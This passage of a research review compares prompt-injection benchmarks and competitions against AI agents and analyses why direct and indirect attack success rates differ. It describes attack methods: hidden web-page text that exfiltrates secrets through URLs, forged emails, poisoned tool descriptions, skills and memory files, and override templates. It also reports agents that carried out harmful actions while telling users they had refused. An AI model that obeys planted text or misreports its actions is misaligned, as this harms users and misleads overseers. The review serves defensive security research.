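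Because the snapshot starts after the hostile document has arrived, the researchers don't need to simulate the rest of the agent. The method measures the chance that an attack succeeds if the model reads it. As the researchers acknowledge, it can't estimate how likely the assistant is to retrieve the document.

Attackers target four of the ten agents directly and the other six indirectly. The direct attackers try to extract a cycling coach's instructions, list a shopping agent's tools, make a mental-health chatbot swear, and get an office assistant to email all staff in the chief executive's name. The indirect attacks arrive through a web page, a tool description, a memory entry, an uploaded PDF, a coding agent's rule file and the court document. Each agent comes in three versions: one with minimal security instructions, one with stronger instructions and, where relevant, additional harmless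 material in the context, and one in which the model also judges its own output.

The researchers recruited 947 people and assigned each at random to one of seven models. Participants saw a score from 0 to 100 after every attempt and passed a level with anything above 75. They produced 194,331 distinct attacks, of which 10,935, or 5.6%, passed. The benchmark, called b3, uses the 210 strongest: seven for each version of each agent. The researchers try all 21 attacks written for an agent on each of its three versions, and run each one five times. A model's vulnerability score *V* is the average of those results:

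*V* = average over 30 snapshots of (average over 21 attacks of (average score over 5 runs))

This amounts to 3,150 scored outputs per model. Bazinska and colleagues tested 34 models, some both with and without reasoning. The *V* scores they print for models with reasoning range from 0.20 for Grok 4 to 0.59 for Qwen3 32B. Reasoning lowered the score for most models, and model size made no consistent difference.

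Bazinska and colleagues break the scores down by route and type of task only in charts without printed values. In these charts, the models rank in roughly the same order for resistance to direct and indirect attacks. Even with exact averages, the two routes would be hard to compare because the scoring rules differ. The cycling coach's score depends on how much of the hidden instructions appears in the reply, while the mental-health chatbot's depends on the proportion of swear words, so a score of 0.5 doesn't represent the same degree of success in both cases.

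The office assistant and the legal assistant offer the closest match between a direct and an indirect attack. Both attackers want the agent to send a particular email, and both are scored by comparing that email's fields with the intended ones. But the direct attacker wants an impersonation and the indirect attacker wants a leak, and the models see very different contexts. The benchmark is well suited to choosing a model for an agent, but to measure the effect of the attack route, it would need to test the same goal with the attack inserted at two different places.

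### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Other competitions have tested only indirect attacks. LLMail-Inject, an email contest, collected 208,095 distinct attacks from 839 people (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena covered a wider range of agents. Its 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents with tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, 15 involved coding agents, and eight involved agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

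Participants usually had to hide the attack as well as carry it out. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attack succeeds if the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, without showing the user that anything is wrong. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the visible reply. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks, seven used only the program and two used only the language model.

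After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 8.5%. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents with tools, 3.1% against agents operating a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. These figures exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

The concealment requirement lowered the success rates considerably. About 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed both checks. An attacker who wants to steal a file and doesn't care whether the victim later finds out would succeed more often than the published rate.

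Dziemian and colleagues nevertheless call their results an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Their attackers could read the whole conversation before the planted text appeared, and knew the exact action they had to cause, including details such as an email's identifier. Real attackers usually have to guess these things. The organisers also switched off reasoning on most of the models and asked the model companies to turn off the filters that some of them normally run alongside their models.

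The percentages are averages over everybody's attempts, including beginners', and they leave out attacks that develop over several turns. A skilled attacker could therefore exceed them, although "upper bound" is a fair comment on these conditions.

The success rates also combine the difficulty of finding an attack with the chance that it works once found. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, the attacks worked again at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average to find a text that works against Claude Opus 4.5. But if the attacker publishes only that text, each agent that reads it in the same situation may have about a 50% chance of obeying. The earlier example of a page read by 10,000 agents assumed a 0.5% chance per reading, which would be far too low for such a page. Agents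 that read it during other tasks would be harder to compromise, but the reruns don't measure how much harder.

Some attacks worked in many situations. The researchers found 63 nearly identical texts that all presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. Together, these texts succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The 44 attacks selected from those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

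The 27.1% success rate from 2025 and the 2026 rates of 0.5% to 8.5% can't be compared to measure progress, because the models, scenarios and success criteria all changed, and apparently the unit of counting did too. In the later contest, participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. Its 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The earlier challenge had a similar success rate of 3.4% of attempts, while its table by route gives 12.7%. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the table may count only submitted attacks.

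If so, the 27.1% partly reflects how well people could tell that an attack had worked. A deleted calendar is easy to recognise, but someone trying to get forbidden content out of an agent may submit many borderline replies. That would be another reason for the gap between direct and indirect attacks in 2025, unrelated to how vulnerable the agents were.

The 2026 figures also can't be compared with any rate for direct attacks, including the 5.7% from 2025. The 2026 contest had no direct attacks, and a direct attack doesn't have to be hidden from the user, because the user is the attacker.

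### Newer results

Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their benchmark every quarter with new competitions, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a further challenge in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The newest figures for individual models, however, come from an "IPI benchmark" (IPI usually stands for indirect prompt injection), whose results Schneier (2026) reproduced in July 2026 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Against Claude Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT 5.6 Sol, the most capable variant of OpenAI's GPT 5.6. For two smaller variants, the 15-attempt figures were 30.4% and 43.9%.

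Retrying helped less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. At a 3.1% success rate per attempt, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵), nearly twice the measured rate for GPT 5.6 Sol. Again, this is probably because some targets are much easier than others. The post doesn't explain how the attacks were made or who built the benchmark, so the comparison between models is more useful than the absolute rates.

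A smaller contest in 2026 restricted attackers much more. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his personal agent and try to make it reveal a secret. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions never to disclose credentials or run commands because of an email. These attacks were indirect because the agent served Irarrázaval, not the people emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none got the secret.

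If those attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per email would be below about 0.05%, with 95% confidence. They probably weren't independent, since many people must have tried the same well-known tricks. The contest also covered only one agent and one secret. This agent had a newer model than the arena's agents and a rule written for exactly this attack, and its attackers worked from outside by email. Any of these differences could explain the lack of successes.

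## Benchmarks that test both routes on the same agents

A benchmark runs the same attacks on every agent. This avoids one weakness of the Agent Red Teaming challenge, in which people chose their own scenarios and how long to keep trying. Several benchmarks have tested both direct and indirect attacks on the same agents, but their results conflict. Most gave the two kinds of attacker different goals, and in one the "direct" attacker wasn't the user.

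### Two early comparisons

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, tested agents for ten kinds of work, such as investment and IT management, on 13 models. Every attack tried to make the agent use a tool that the attacker had added to the agent's toolkit. One attack, for example, told the agent to delete a customer database. The researchers put the instruction in the user's prompt, in the result of a tool the agent had called, or in the agent's memory of earlier tasks. They used the same five templates for prompts and tool results. The simplest added the instruction to the end of the existing text, and others first told the agent that its original task was complete or that it should disregard earlier instructions.

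Averaged over the 13 models, attacks succeeded 72.68% of the time through the user's prompt, 27.55% through tool results and 7.92% through memory. An attack through memory works only if the agent retrieves the false record during a later task and copies the plan in it. Attacks through the prompt succeeded more often than attacks through tool results for every model except GPT-4o, where the rates were 60.35% and 62.45%. GPT-4o also refused more often when the instruction was in the prompt (20.05% of tasks) than when it was in a tool result (6.50%).

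Zhang and colleagues call attacks through the prompt "direct prompt injections", but they assume the attacker is a third party who can alter the prompt before the agent receives it. The attacker could be a dishonest prompt-writing service that the user relies on, or someone who has compromised the chatbot and intercepts messages. The user wants an ordinary task done and is the victim. Classified by who wrote the hostile text, all of these attacks are indirect, although some of the text arrives in the user's role. The 72.68% therefore measures how often agents obey a tampered message, not how often a dishonest customer could cheat an operator.

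The gap between prompts and tool results also depends on how capable the agents were, and much of it probably comes from agents too weak to be worth attacking indirectly. Hostile text in a prompt is in the context from the start, but an agent reads a hostile tool result only if it manages to call the tool. Without any attack, the agents completed only 29.46% of their tasks on average, and those on Mixtral-8x7B completed none. For the four models that completed at least half of their tasks, attacks succeeded on average 83.2% of the time through the prompt and 52.6% through tool results. For the other nine, the rates were 68.0% and 16.4%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is an exception, since it completed only 8% of its tasks but still obeyed 55.10% of the attacks in tool results.

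A year later, *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking. DoomArena is software that inserts attacks into existing agent benchmarks and lets users choose which part of the agent's surroundings is hostile. In the main example, attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 2.7% of the time when the user was malicious and 39.1% of the time when the product catalogue was malicious.

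The full results show that the two attacks differed in more than their route. The malicious user was an airline customer who tried to get the agent to issue compensation or an upgrade that the customer wasn't owed. The malicious catalogue was in an online shop, and the attacker who controlled it wanted the shopper's personal details, such as a name and ZIP code. (The caption of the example places both attacks in the airline setting, but the results table lists the catalogue attack under retail.) An airline agent has a clear reason to refuse an unearned upgrade, whereas giving a shop a customer's name and ZIP code is a normal part of placing an order. The two agents also used different strategies for choosing their next action.

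The example is also the most extreme of the three available. For GPT-4o, the success rate was 29.3% with the malicious user and 34.8% with the malicious catalogue. For GPT-4o mini, the rates were 11.0% and 17.4%. The 2.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from three runs of 50 tasks, so it represents four successes.

Boisvert and colleagues also ran the two attackers together in the shop, with the user now seeking an unauthorised refund. Against GPT-4o, the refund attack rarely succeeded alone in most types of task, and it tended to succeed when the catalogue attack did. The two attackers now shared a setting but still had different goals.

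### DTap

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison on newer models. The benchmark includes more than 50 simulated services, including copies of Gmail, Slack and PayPal, and its tasks cover 14 domains such as finance, travel and medical services. It has 1,998 indirect attack tasks, 1,878 direct ones and 2,806 harmless tasks that measure whether the agents are useful.

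In an indirect task, the user makes a legitimate request, but a third party has planted text in something the agent will read or load. For example, an attacker plants a forged email thread in which the user seems to have approved sharing customer records, and the agent retrieves the records and sends them out. In a direct task, the user is the attacker and tries to get the agent to do something harmful. This includes misuse, such as harming other people or breaking into their systems.

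For each harmful goal, Chen and colleagues wrote a program that inspects the simulated services after the agent has finished. It checks, for instance, whether the records reached the attacker's account or a payment went through. This detects harmful actions that a judge reading only the agent's reply would count as refusals. Agents built with OpenAI's Agents SDK or Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) often made several tool calls at once, carried out the harmful action, and then told the user they couldn't help.

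The researchers used another AI agent to produce the attacks. It received a harmful goal, chose from more than 200 attack strategies, and tried an attack on a surrogate agent built with OpenAI's SDK on GPT-5.1. If the attack failed, a model examined the surrogate's actions to find out why, for example whether it had never opened the planted email or had read it and rejected the instruction. The attacking agent then revised the attack, for up to ten rounds. The researchers picked the benchmark's attacks from those that had worked and ran them unchanged on eight other agents.

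Each of the eight combines a model with a harness, which is the software that runs the agent's loop and its tools. These are the success rates:

| Harness | Model | Direct (%) | Indirect (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.4 | 51.0 | 40.0 | +11.0 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.7 | +12.1 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | GPT-OSS-120B | 46.5 | 28.5 | +18.0 |
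| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9 | 25.2 | +1.7 |
| Google ADK | Gemini 3 Pro | 47.9 | 55.7 | −7.8 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.5 | 28.9 | 17.7 | +11.2 |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.2 | 38.6 | 35.6 | +3.0 |
| OpenClaw | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6 | 41.7 | +17.9 |

Direct attacks succeeded more often than indirect ones against seven of the eight agents. The average success rate across all eight was 44.8% for direct attacks and 36.4% for indirect ones. Chen and colleagues report "over a 20% gap", but in their table the gap ranges from 1.7 to 18.0 percentage points for those seven agents. Chance could explain the two smallest gaps.

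The exception is Gemini 3 Pro, for which Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The one that seems more likely is that the agent has strong safeguards against harmful requests from users, but these work less well on text from other sources. The other is that it follows instructions less closely, so it also follows fewer malicious ones. This doesn't fit their results very well, because it completed 87.0% of the harmless tasks, the highest share of the eight agents.

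The gap between the success rates of direct and indirect attacks depends on the harness as well as the model. For GPT-5.2, the gap was 12.1 points in OpenAI's SDK and 3.0 points in OpenClaw, where both kinds of attack succeeded less often.

The ranking also changes with the type of work. On tasks involving research or the Windows operating system, direct attacks succeeded more often against all eight agents. On web-browsing tasks, indirect attacks succeeded more often against six of the eight. The two routes nearly tied overall against Claude Code, but direct attacks succeeded much more often than indirect ones in medical services (75.1% vs. 51.7%) and much less often in telecommunications (23.5% vs. 49.5%). Each overall rate gives the 14 domains equal weight, so a different selection of domains could easily have changed the result for this agent.

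When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the harmful goals as plain requests, almost all of them refused, and the success rate was close to zero. The direct success rates of 26.9% to 59.6% therefore depend on disguising the request. A determined user with good attack software would often succeed where a casual user who just asks for something harmful would mostly fail.

### Limits of the DTap comparison

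Every attack in the benchmark had already worked on the surrogate, so the success rates measure how well finished attacks transfer to other agents, not how hard they were to find. Suppose the attacking agent finds a working direct attack for 20 of 100 goals and a working indirect attack for 80 of 100, and half of each kind then work on another agent. The benchmark would report 50% for both routes, but an attacker starting with 100 goals would achieve 10 directly and 40 indirectly. A proper comparison would also need the number of goals for which the attacking agent found no working attack by each route.

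The choice of surrogate may also affect the results, because an attack that fooled GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's SDK should transfer best to similar agents. If direct attacks depend more on a model's particular training than indirect attacks do, the gap could be different for agents less like the surrogate. The table gives only weak support for this. The gap is large for both newer GPT models in OpenAI's SDK, but even larger for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw.

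The direct and indirect tasks also have different goals. Chen and colleagues based both sets of goals on the rules that govern each domain, such as PayPal's terms of use or financial regulations, which probably makes them more alike than the two goals in DoomArena, but they didn't give each goal to both kinds of attacker. They found that agents were better at refusing to produce forbidden content than at noticing a data leak spread over several ordinary-looking steps. If one set of tasks includes more leaks than the other, attacks in that set would succeed more often regardless of the route.

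Direct attackers in DTap could also plant text, for example by both sending the agent a malicious request and altering a tool it would use, so some successes counted as direct may have depended partly on the indirect route. This doesn't seem to explain why direct attacks succeeded more often. Chen and colleagues also report success rates for attacks made through the prompt alone, including 49.3% for GPT-5.4, 57.2% for GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's SDK, and 31.7% for Claude Code. Each of these is higher than the same agent's indirect rate.

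Weak agents may have distorted this comparison too. GPT-OSS-120B, which has the largest gap, completed only 36.2% of the harmless tasks. An agent that fails partway through a user's request may never reach the planted text, so the attack can fail without the agent having resisted it.

### Why the studies disagree

The four main comparisons differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

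| Study | Higher success rate | Attackers' goals | What attackers know | Number of tries | Models | Who the "direct" attacker is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Direct, on 12 of 13 models | Same for both routes | The added tools, but not the model | Fixed templates, no revision | GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | A third party who alters the user's prompt |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Indirect, on all 3 models | Compensation (direct), personal details (indirect) | Which part of the agent's surroundings they control | Each task run three times | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A dishonest customer |
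| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Indirect, overall | Different scenarios for each route | The conversation and the result of each try | As many as participants wanted | 22 models from early 2025 or before | The user |
| Chen and colleagues | Direct, on 7 of 8 agents | Two separate sets of goals | How the surrogate responds | Up to ten rounds on the surrogate, then one fixed attack | GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | The user, who may also plant text |

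Differences between models can't be the main reason for the conflict, because Agent Security Bench and DoomArena tested the same ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct attacks succeeded 90.75% of the time in Agent Security Bench, which altered the prompt, and 2.7% of the time in DoomArena, which used a dishonest customer. Indirect attacks succeeded 59.70% and 39.1% of the time, respectively. The two teams may have used different versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap in the direct rates. The attackers' goals are a more likely explanation. Agent Security Bench's attacker tried to make the agent use a tool it already had, through instructions that seemed to come from its own user, while DoomArena's customer argued with the agent to get it to break an airline's rules.

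The attacker's goal can reverse the ranking even if an agent consistently trusts users more than tools. Suppose an agent obeys instructions at these invented rates:

| What the text asks for | In the user's message | In a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Forward a document | 90% | 30% |
| Send out fraudulent advertising | 6% | 2% |

For both requests, the agent is three times as likely to obey the user's message as planted text. But a user who asks for their own document isn't attacking anyone, so a benchmark wouldn't include the 90% rate for that request. It would probably use the fraudulent advertising request for direct attacks and the document request for indirect ones, and would report success rates of 6% and 30%. The rates in the 2025 competition were similar, at 5.7% and 27.1%.

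This account fits the other studies reasonably well. Agent Security Bench used the same goals for both routes and found attacks in the user's message far more effective than planted text. DoomArena gave the indirect attacker a more ordinary-looking goal and found the reverse. DTap found direct attacks modestly more effective, using goals that agents nearly always refuse when stated plainly. If this was true of the indirect goals as well as the direct ones, indirect attackers lost much of the advantage of requesting ordinary actions, which would help explain the result. But nobody has tested this explanation by swapping the goals between the two routes, and other differences between the studies could also contribute.

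Either direct or indirect attacks could rank as more successful in a study that put more effort into them. In DTap, disguising and revising the direct requests raised their success rates from nearly zero to between 26.9% and 59.6%, a larger change than any gap between the two routes. Agent Security Bench used fixed templates for both routes. This treats them equally but probably underrates human attackers, who would revise failed attempts.

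Jiang and colleagues gave both kinds of attacker in AgentLAB a similar system, in which one model plans the attack, another writes and revises it, and a third judges the result. Their most successful attacks came from users. The indirect attacker could also watch what the agent did and write new hostile text for later steps, which someone who plants a web page and leaves could not do. The attackers' goals differed too: users tried to get agents to carry out plainly malicious tasks, while in one indirect attack, text in product descriptions gradually turned a shopping agent from looking for low prices to favouring a brand.

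Studies also plant text in different places, and the average success rate they report for indirect attacks depends heavily on which places they pick. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, found that an agent on GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction 2.6 times as often when it was planted in a project's documentation as when it was planted in the code or data files.

Newer models may be improving more against indirect attacks than against direct ones, though the evidence is thin. In OpenClaw, replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 cut the success rate of indirect attacks by half, from 35.6% to 17.7%, and that of direct attacks by only a quarter, from 38.6% to 28.9%. If developers are getting better at training models to ignore planted text, later studies should find that direct attacks outperform indirect ones by a wider margin. But in OpenAI's SDK, the change from GPT-5.2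 to GPT-5.4 reduced both rates by about the same proportion. All of these attacks were developed on GPT-5.1, and the two kinds may have lost effectiveness on newer models at different rates.

### An experiment that would isolate the route

To isolate the effect of the route, researchers would have to keep the goal, the agent and the attacker's effort the same and change only where the hostile text enters.

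The attack's goal has to be something that neither the user nor a third party may ask for. Deleting the user's calendar doesn't qualify, because the user is allowed to ask for that. A suitable test could use a support agent that can open every customer's account but must never send one customer's records to anyone else. In the direct condition, a customer asks the agent to send another person's records to a given address. In the indirect condition, a customer asks an innocent question about an old support ticket, which contains text asking for the same records to be sent to the same address. The agent should withhold the records in both cases, and one program can check both results by looking at what the agent sent.

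Both conditions need the same model, harness, standing instructions and tools. The researchers should also check whether the agent opened the ticket, and report results for all runs and separately for the runs in which it did. Only the results for all runs reflect how hard it is to get the agent to read planted text.

Keeping the effort the same is harder. Identical wording can make the comparison unfair, because a sentence that sounds natural from a customer can look strange in a ticket. A fuller design would have attackers write some texts for the chat and others for the ticket, then try every text in both places. If text written for tickets also works better in the chat, the attackers wrote better text for tickets. If each text works best in the place it was written for, the result depends on how well the text fits its surroundings. The researchers should assign attackers to the two conditions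 at random and give everyone the same number of tries and the same feedback.

Comparing each goal with itself removes the differences in difficulty between goals. If *U*ᵍ is the success rate for goal *g* in the user's message and *T*ᵍ is the rate for the same goal in a tool result, then over *G* goals:

effect of the route = (1/*G*) × Σ (*U*ᵍ − *T*ᵍ)

The experiment needs many goals, because repeating one goal hundreds of times reveals little about the others. If the difference *U*ᵍ − *T*ᵍ has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across goals, which is a guess, then 100 goals would give a margin of error of about 8 points at 95% confidence, which is about the size of the average gap in DTap. Using 400 goals would reduce the margin to about 4 points.

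This design would show whether an agent gives more weight to text from a user than to text from a tool. To estimate practical risk, researchers would need a second version with realistic attackers, in which users can retry repeatedly and the person who planted the ticket has to wait. Running both versions would show how much of any difference comes from the model and how much from the attackers' circumstances.

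### The closest existing test

In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) came close to this design. They put identical hostile instructions in the user's message and in material supplied by tools, and tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In 24 of the 98 cases, the hostile text arrives in a tool result. For instance, a user asks the agent to summarise the latest email, which contains a false system notice telling the agent to send data to an outside address. In the matching case, the user pastes the same email into the chat and asks for a summary. The agent has the same tools either way, and a program checks whether it made the tool call the attacker wanted.

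The models obeyed the text in 250 of 720 runs (34.7%) when it was in the user's message and in 84 of 720 (11.7%) when it was in a tool result. All ten models obeyed it more often in the user's message, but the gap varied widely. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed it in 27 of 72 runs when it was in the user's message and in 24 of 72 when it was in the tool result, while DeepSeek V3 obeyed it 20 times in the user's message and once in the tool result. The overall ratio of about three to one is close to that in Agent Security Bench, where the rates were 72.68% and 27.55%.

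Giving the model the same tools in both conditions reversed Syed and Yasaei's result for Qwen3 Next 80B. They first compared tool-based attacks with a plain chat, where the model had no tools to act with. Over all 98 cases, it obeyed 41.5% of the tool-based attacks and 16.0% of those in the plain chat, so it seemed to trust tools more than users. Once the chat version had the same tools, the model obeyed 83.7% of the attacks in the user's message. Comparing a chatbot's resistance to jailbreaks with an agent's resistance to planted text could easily produce the same mistake.

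Another 50 cases show why the choice of goal matters. In these, a tool's description contains the hostile instruction, such as one to change the recipient of an email. In the matching version of that example, the user asks for an email to one address and then says to use a different one. The models obeyed 75.2% of the time when the instruction was in the user's message and 49.7% when it was in the tool's description. But an agent that sends an email to the address the user has just given is arguably doing its job. The pasted emails avoid this problem because the hostile text is plainly part of someone else's message in both versions.

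The pasted emails don't test a dishonest user either, because a third party wrote them and the user is the victim, as in Agent Security Bench. Both studies support the claim that models are more likely to obey text in the user's role, whoever wrote it. A real direct attacker could also argue, lie about their identity and try again after a refusal, but neither study tests these tactics.

The test has other limits. The 720 runs in each condition come from 24 cases, each run three times on ten models, so they contain much less information than 720 separate cases would. Each attack was a single, fixed message in English. The agents had no standing instructions from an operator, and the ten models didn't include the closed models that run most of the agents in DTap.

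Two other studies from 2026 also moved the same hostile text between positions, but only indirect ones, not the user's message. Guo and colleagues moved it among files, messages and other material that agents read. Sakib, Haque and colleagues moved it between tool results and tool descriptions in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026). Syed and Yasaei say the natural next step for their own design is to include attackers who adapt over several turns.

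## Experiments comparing web pages, messages, tools, skills and memory

Indirect attacks can reach an agent through a web page, an email, a tool description or a note the agent saved earlier. Success rates differ so much between these surfaces that an average is a poor guide to any one of them. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-5.3-Codex real email, chat and web access. The agent carried out all 15 of the hostile requests that arrived in group chats and none of the 50 on a public web page.

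### How planted text reaches the agent

Web pages are the easiest place for an attacker to write, because anyone can publish one or post a review on a shop or travel site. When a user asks a question, the agent runs a search and opens one or more of the results. The software converts each page to text and adds it to the context. This usually removes colours, so the model receives white text on a white background like any other text.

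*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on an agent that could open web pages and search a company's internal documents. The user asked for a summary of a blog post. White text in the post told the agent to look up a secret project code, add it to a web address and open that address. When the agent did so, with the same tool it had used to read the post, the code went to the attacker's server, which logged every request. The success rate ranged from 72.4% for Grok 4 to zero for GPT-5 nano, and only five models exceeded 10%. The researchers sent the agent straight to the hostile page, so these rates don't account for the difficulty of getting a page into the search results.

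An email or calendar invitation depends less on luck, because the attacker can send it to a chosen victim. The mail tool returns its text when the agent next checks for messages, either at the user's request or on a schedule. A shared document works in much the same way, but the attacker needs permission to edit it or has to persuade the victim to open a new one. In a group chat, every member can write, and the software may pass a message to the agent as soon as somebody mentions the agent by name.

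Emails and web pages reach the model as tool outputs, since a tool fetches them. Other outputs have less obvious authors. An API, which lets one program request data from another, returns whatever its owner puts in the reply. A command-line tool returns error messages and log lines, which can include text from strangers, such as the name of an uploaded file. The agent reads all of this right after the call, in the middle of its task.

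The agent reads tool descriptions earlier, at the start of the session. When it connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the software puts the list in the context. Normally, only the server's developer or someone who has broken into the server or its source code can write the descriptions. But the server sends the list again at later connections, so a dishonest developer can wait until people have installed the tool and then change its description.

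The agent typically sees a short summary of each installed skill and loads the full instructions when a task seems to need them. The skill's author writes these instructions, but anyone who can change files on the user's computer can alter them. The user has to install the skill first, but strangers can publish skills in public registries, and people often copy each other's agent instructions.

Memory is text that the agent or its user saves for later sessions. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two coding agents that can keep it in ordinary files. Claude Code loads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and OpenAI's Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. These files can refer to others, such as notes on the user's preferences, which enter the context only if the agent opens them. Attackers can't normally write to these files directly, so they have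 to get the agent to save their text, get the user to copy it in, or break into the computer.

### The same text in a tool's output and its description

Sakib and colleagues tested whether hostile text works better in a tool's output or in its description by adding a hostile tool to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. They put identical text at the end of either the tool's output or its description. The text claimed that the tool would give corrupted results unless the agent first completed an extra step, which was the attacker's goal.

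Earlier researchers had shown that attacks placed in tool descriptions can work, a method known as tool poisoning. The MCPTox benchmark tests this method on real MCP servers. But most of this work used attacks written specially for descriptions, so it couldn't separate the effect of an attack's location from the effect of its wording.

Sakib and colleagues tested 13 models. These are the average success rates for six of them and for the whole group:

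| Model | Text in the output (%) | Text in the description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4 | 44.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.3 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5 | 31.5 |

The two averages are fairly close, but of the 13 models, nine obeyed the text more often in the output and four more often in the description. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%), the model that was safer on one surface was less safe on the other. If the two rankings were unrelated, about 39 pairs would change order. Knowing which models resist hostile outputs therefore barely helps predict which resist hostile descriptions. Gemini-3-Flash is involved in 11 of the 35 reversals, but without it, 24 of the remaining 66 pairs (36%) still change order.

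Sakib and colleagues also calculated how far a test of tool outputs alone would underestimate the risk on each model's worse surface. The mean underestimate was 9.1 percentage points and the median was 1.4. Most of the mean comes from Gemini-3-Flash (65.8 points) and GPT-5.4 (29.4 points), and without those two it falls to 2.1. For most models, the usual test of tool outputs comes close to finding the worst case. But the two exceptions were also the only models that scored below 10% on outputs, so a company that chose a model for its low score would have chosen one of the two whose scores most understated the risk.

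The developers of these two models may have trained them to resist hostile tool outputs, which most benchmarks use, more than hostile tool descriptions, but the experiment doesn't test this. Some of the low rates for outputs might also come from agents that never called the tool and so never saw the hostile text.

Even with identical wording, the test isn't perfectly fair, because a demand for a step before using the tool makes sense in a description but reads oddly in the output of a tool that has already run. Wording also had a large effect on its own. In a group of models susceptible to hostile descriptions, the full text succeeded 42.2% of the time. Removing the part that claimed priority over other instructions raised the success rate to 58.3%, while the bare instruction succeeded only 21.7% of the time.

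In a smaller test with four simple scenarios outside AgentDojo, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1 kept their opposite weaknesses, but Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently. It had mostly ignored hostile descriptions in AgentDojo, but here it followed them in 75% of runs and followed hostile outputs in 25%. Within AgentDojo, the surface where a model was more vulnerable on three groups of tasks was also the more vulnerable one on the fourth group 76.9% of the time. Earlier tests of the same model are therefore somewhat informative, but an operator would do better to test both surfaces on the agent it plans to deploy.

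Defences that worked against attacks in tool outputs often failed against attacks in tool descriptions. On banking tasks with three of the models and no defence, attacks succeeded 18.1% of the time through outputs and 51.1% through descriptions. Repeating the user's request during the task cut the rate for outputs to 10.4%, but the rate for descriptions was 54.6%. Putting markers around tool outputs to mark them as untrusted barely changed either rate (17.4% and 53.9%). Both defences deal with text that arrives during the task, whereas a tool's description is in the context before the task begins. A filter that checked the descriptions and withheld some tools from the model reduced both rates to zero, but the agents completed only 27.1% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 64.6% without the filter.

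### Skills and tools compared with emails and web pages

In DTap, Chen and colleagues separated attacks through tool descriptions and skills from attacks through the "environment", their term for the emails, pages, documents and records that an agent works with. Attacks through skills and tools generally succeeded more often, as in these three agents:

| Agent | Environment (%) | Tool (%) | Skill (%) |
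|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 22.2 | 41.7 | 83.3 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 63.4 | 83.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.7 | 31.4 | 27.8 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that agents treat emails and pages as coming from outside, but tools and skills as part of their own setup. This is plausible, since skills are meant to be followed by the agent. Attack success also varied within the environment, and was higher in services built around messages, such as Gmail and WhatsApp, than in payment, shopping and travel services.

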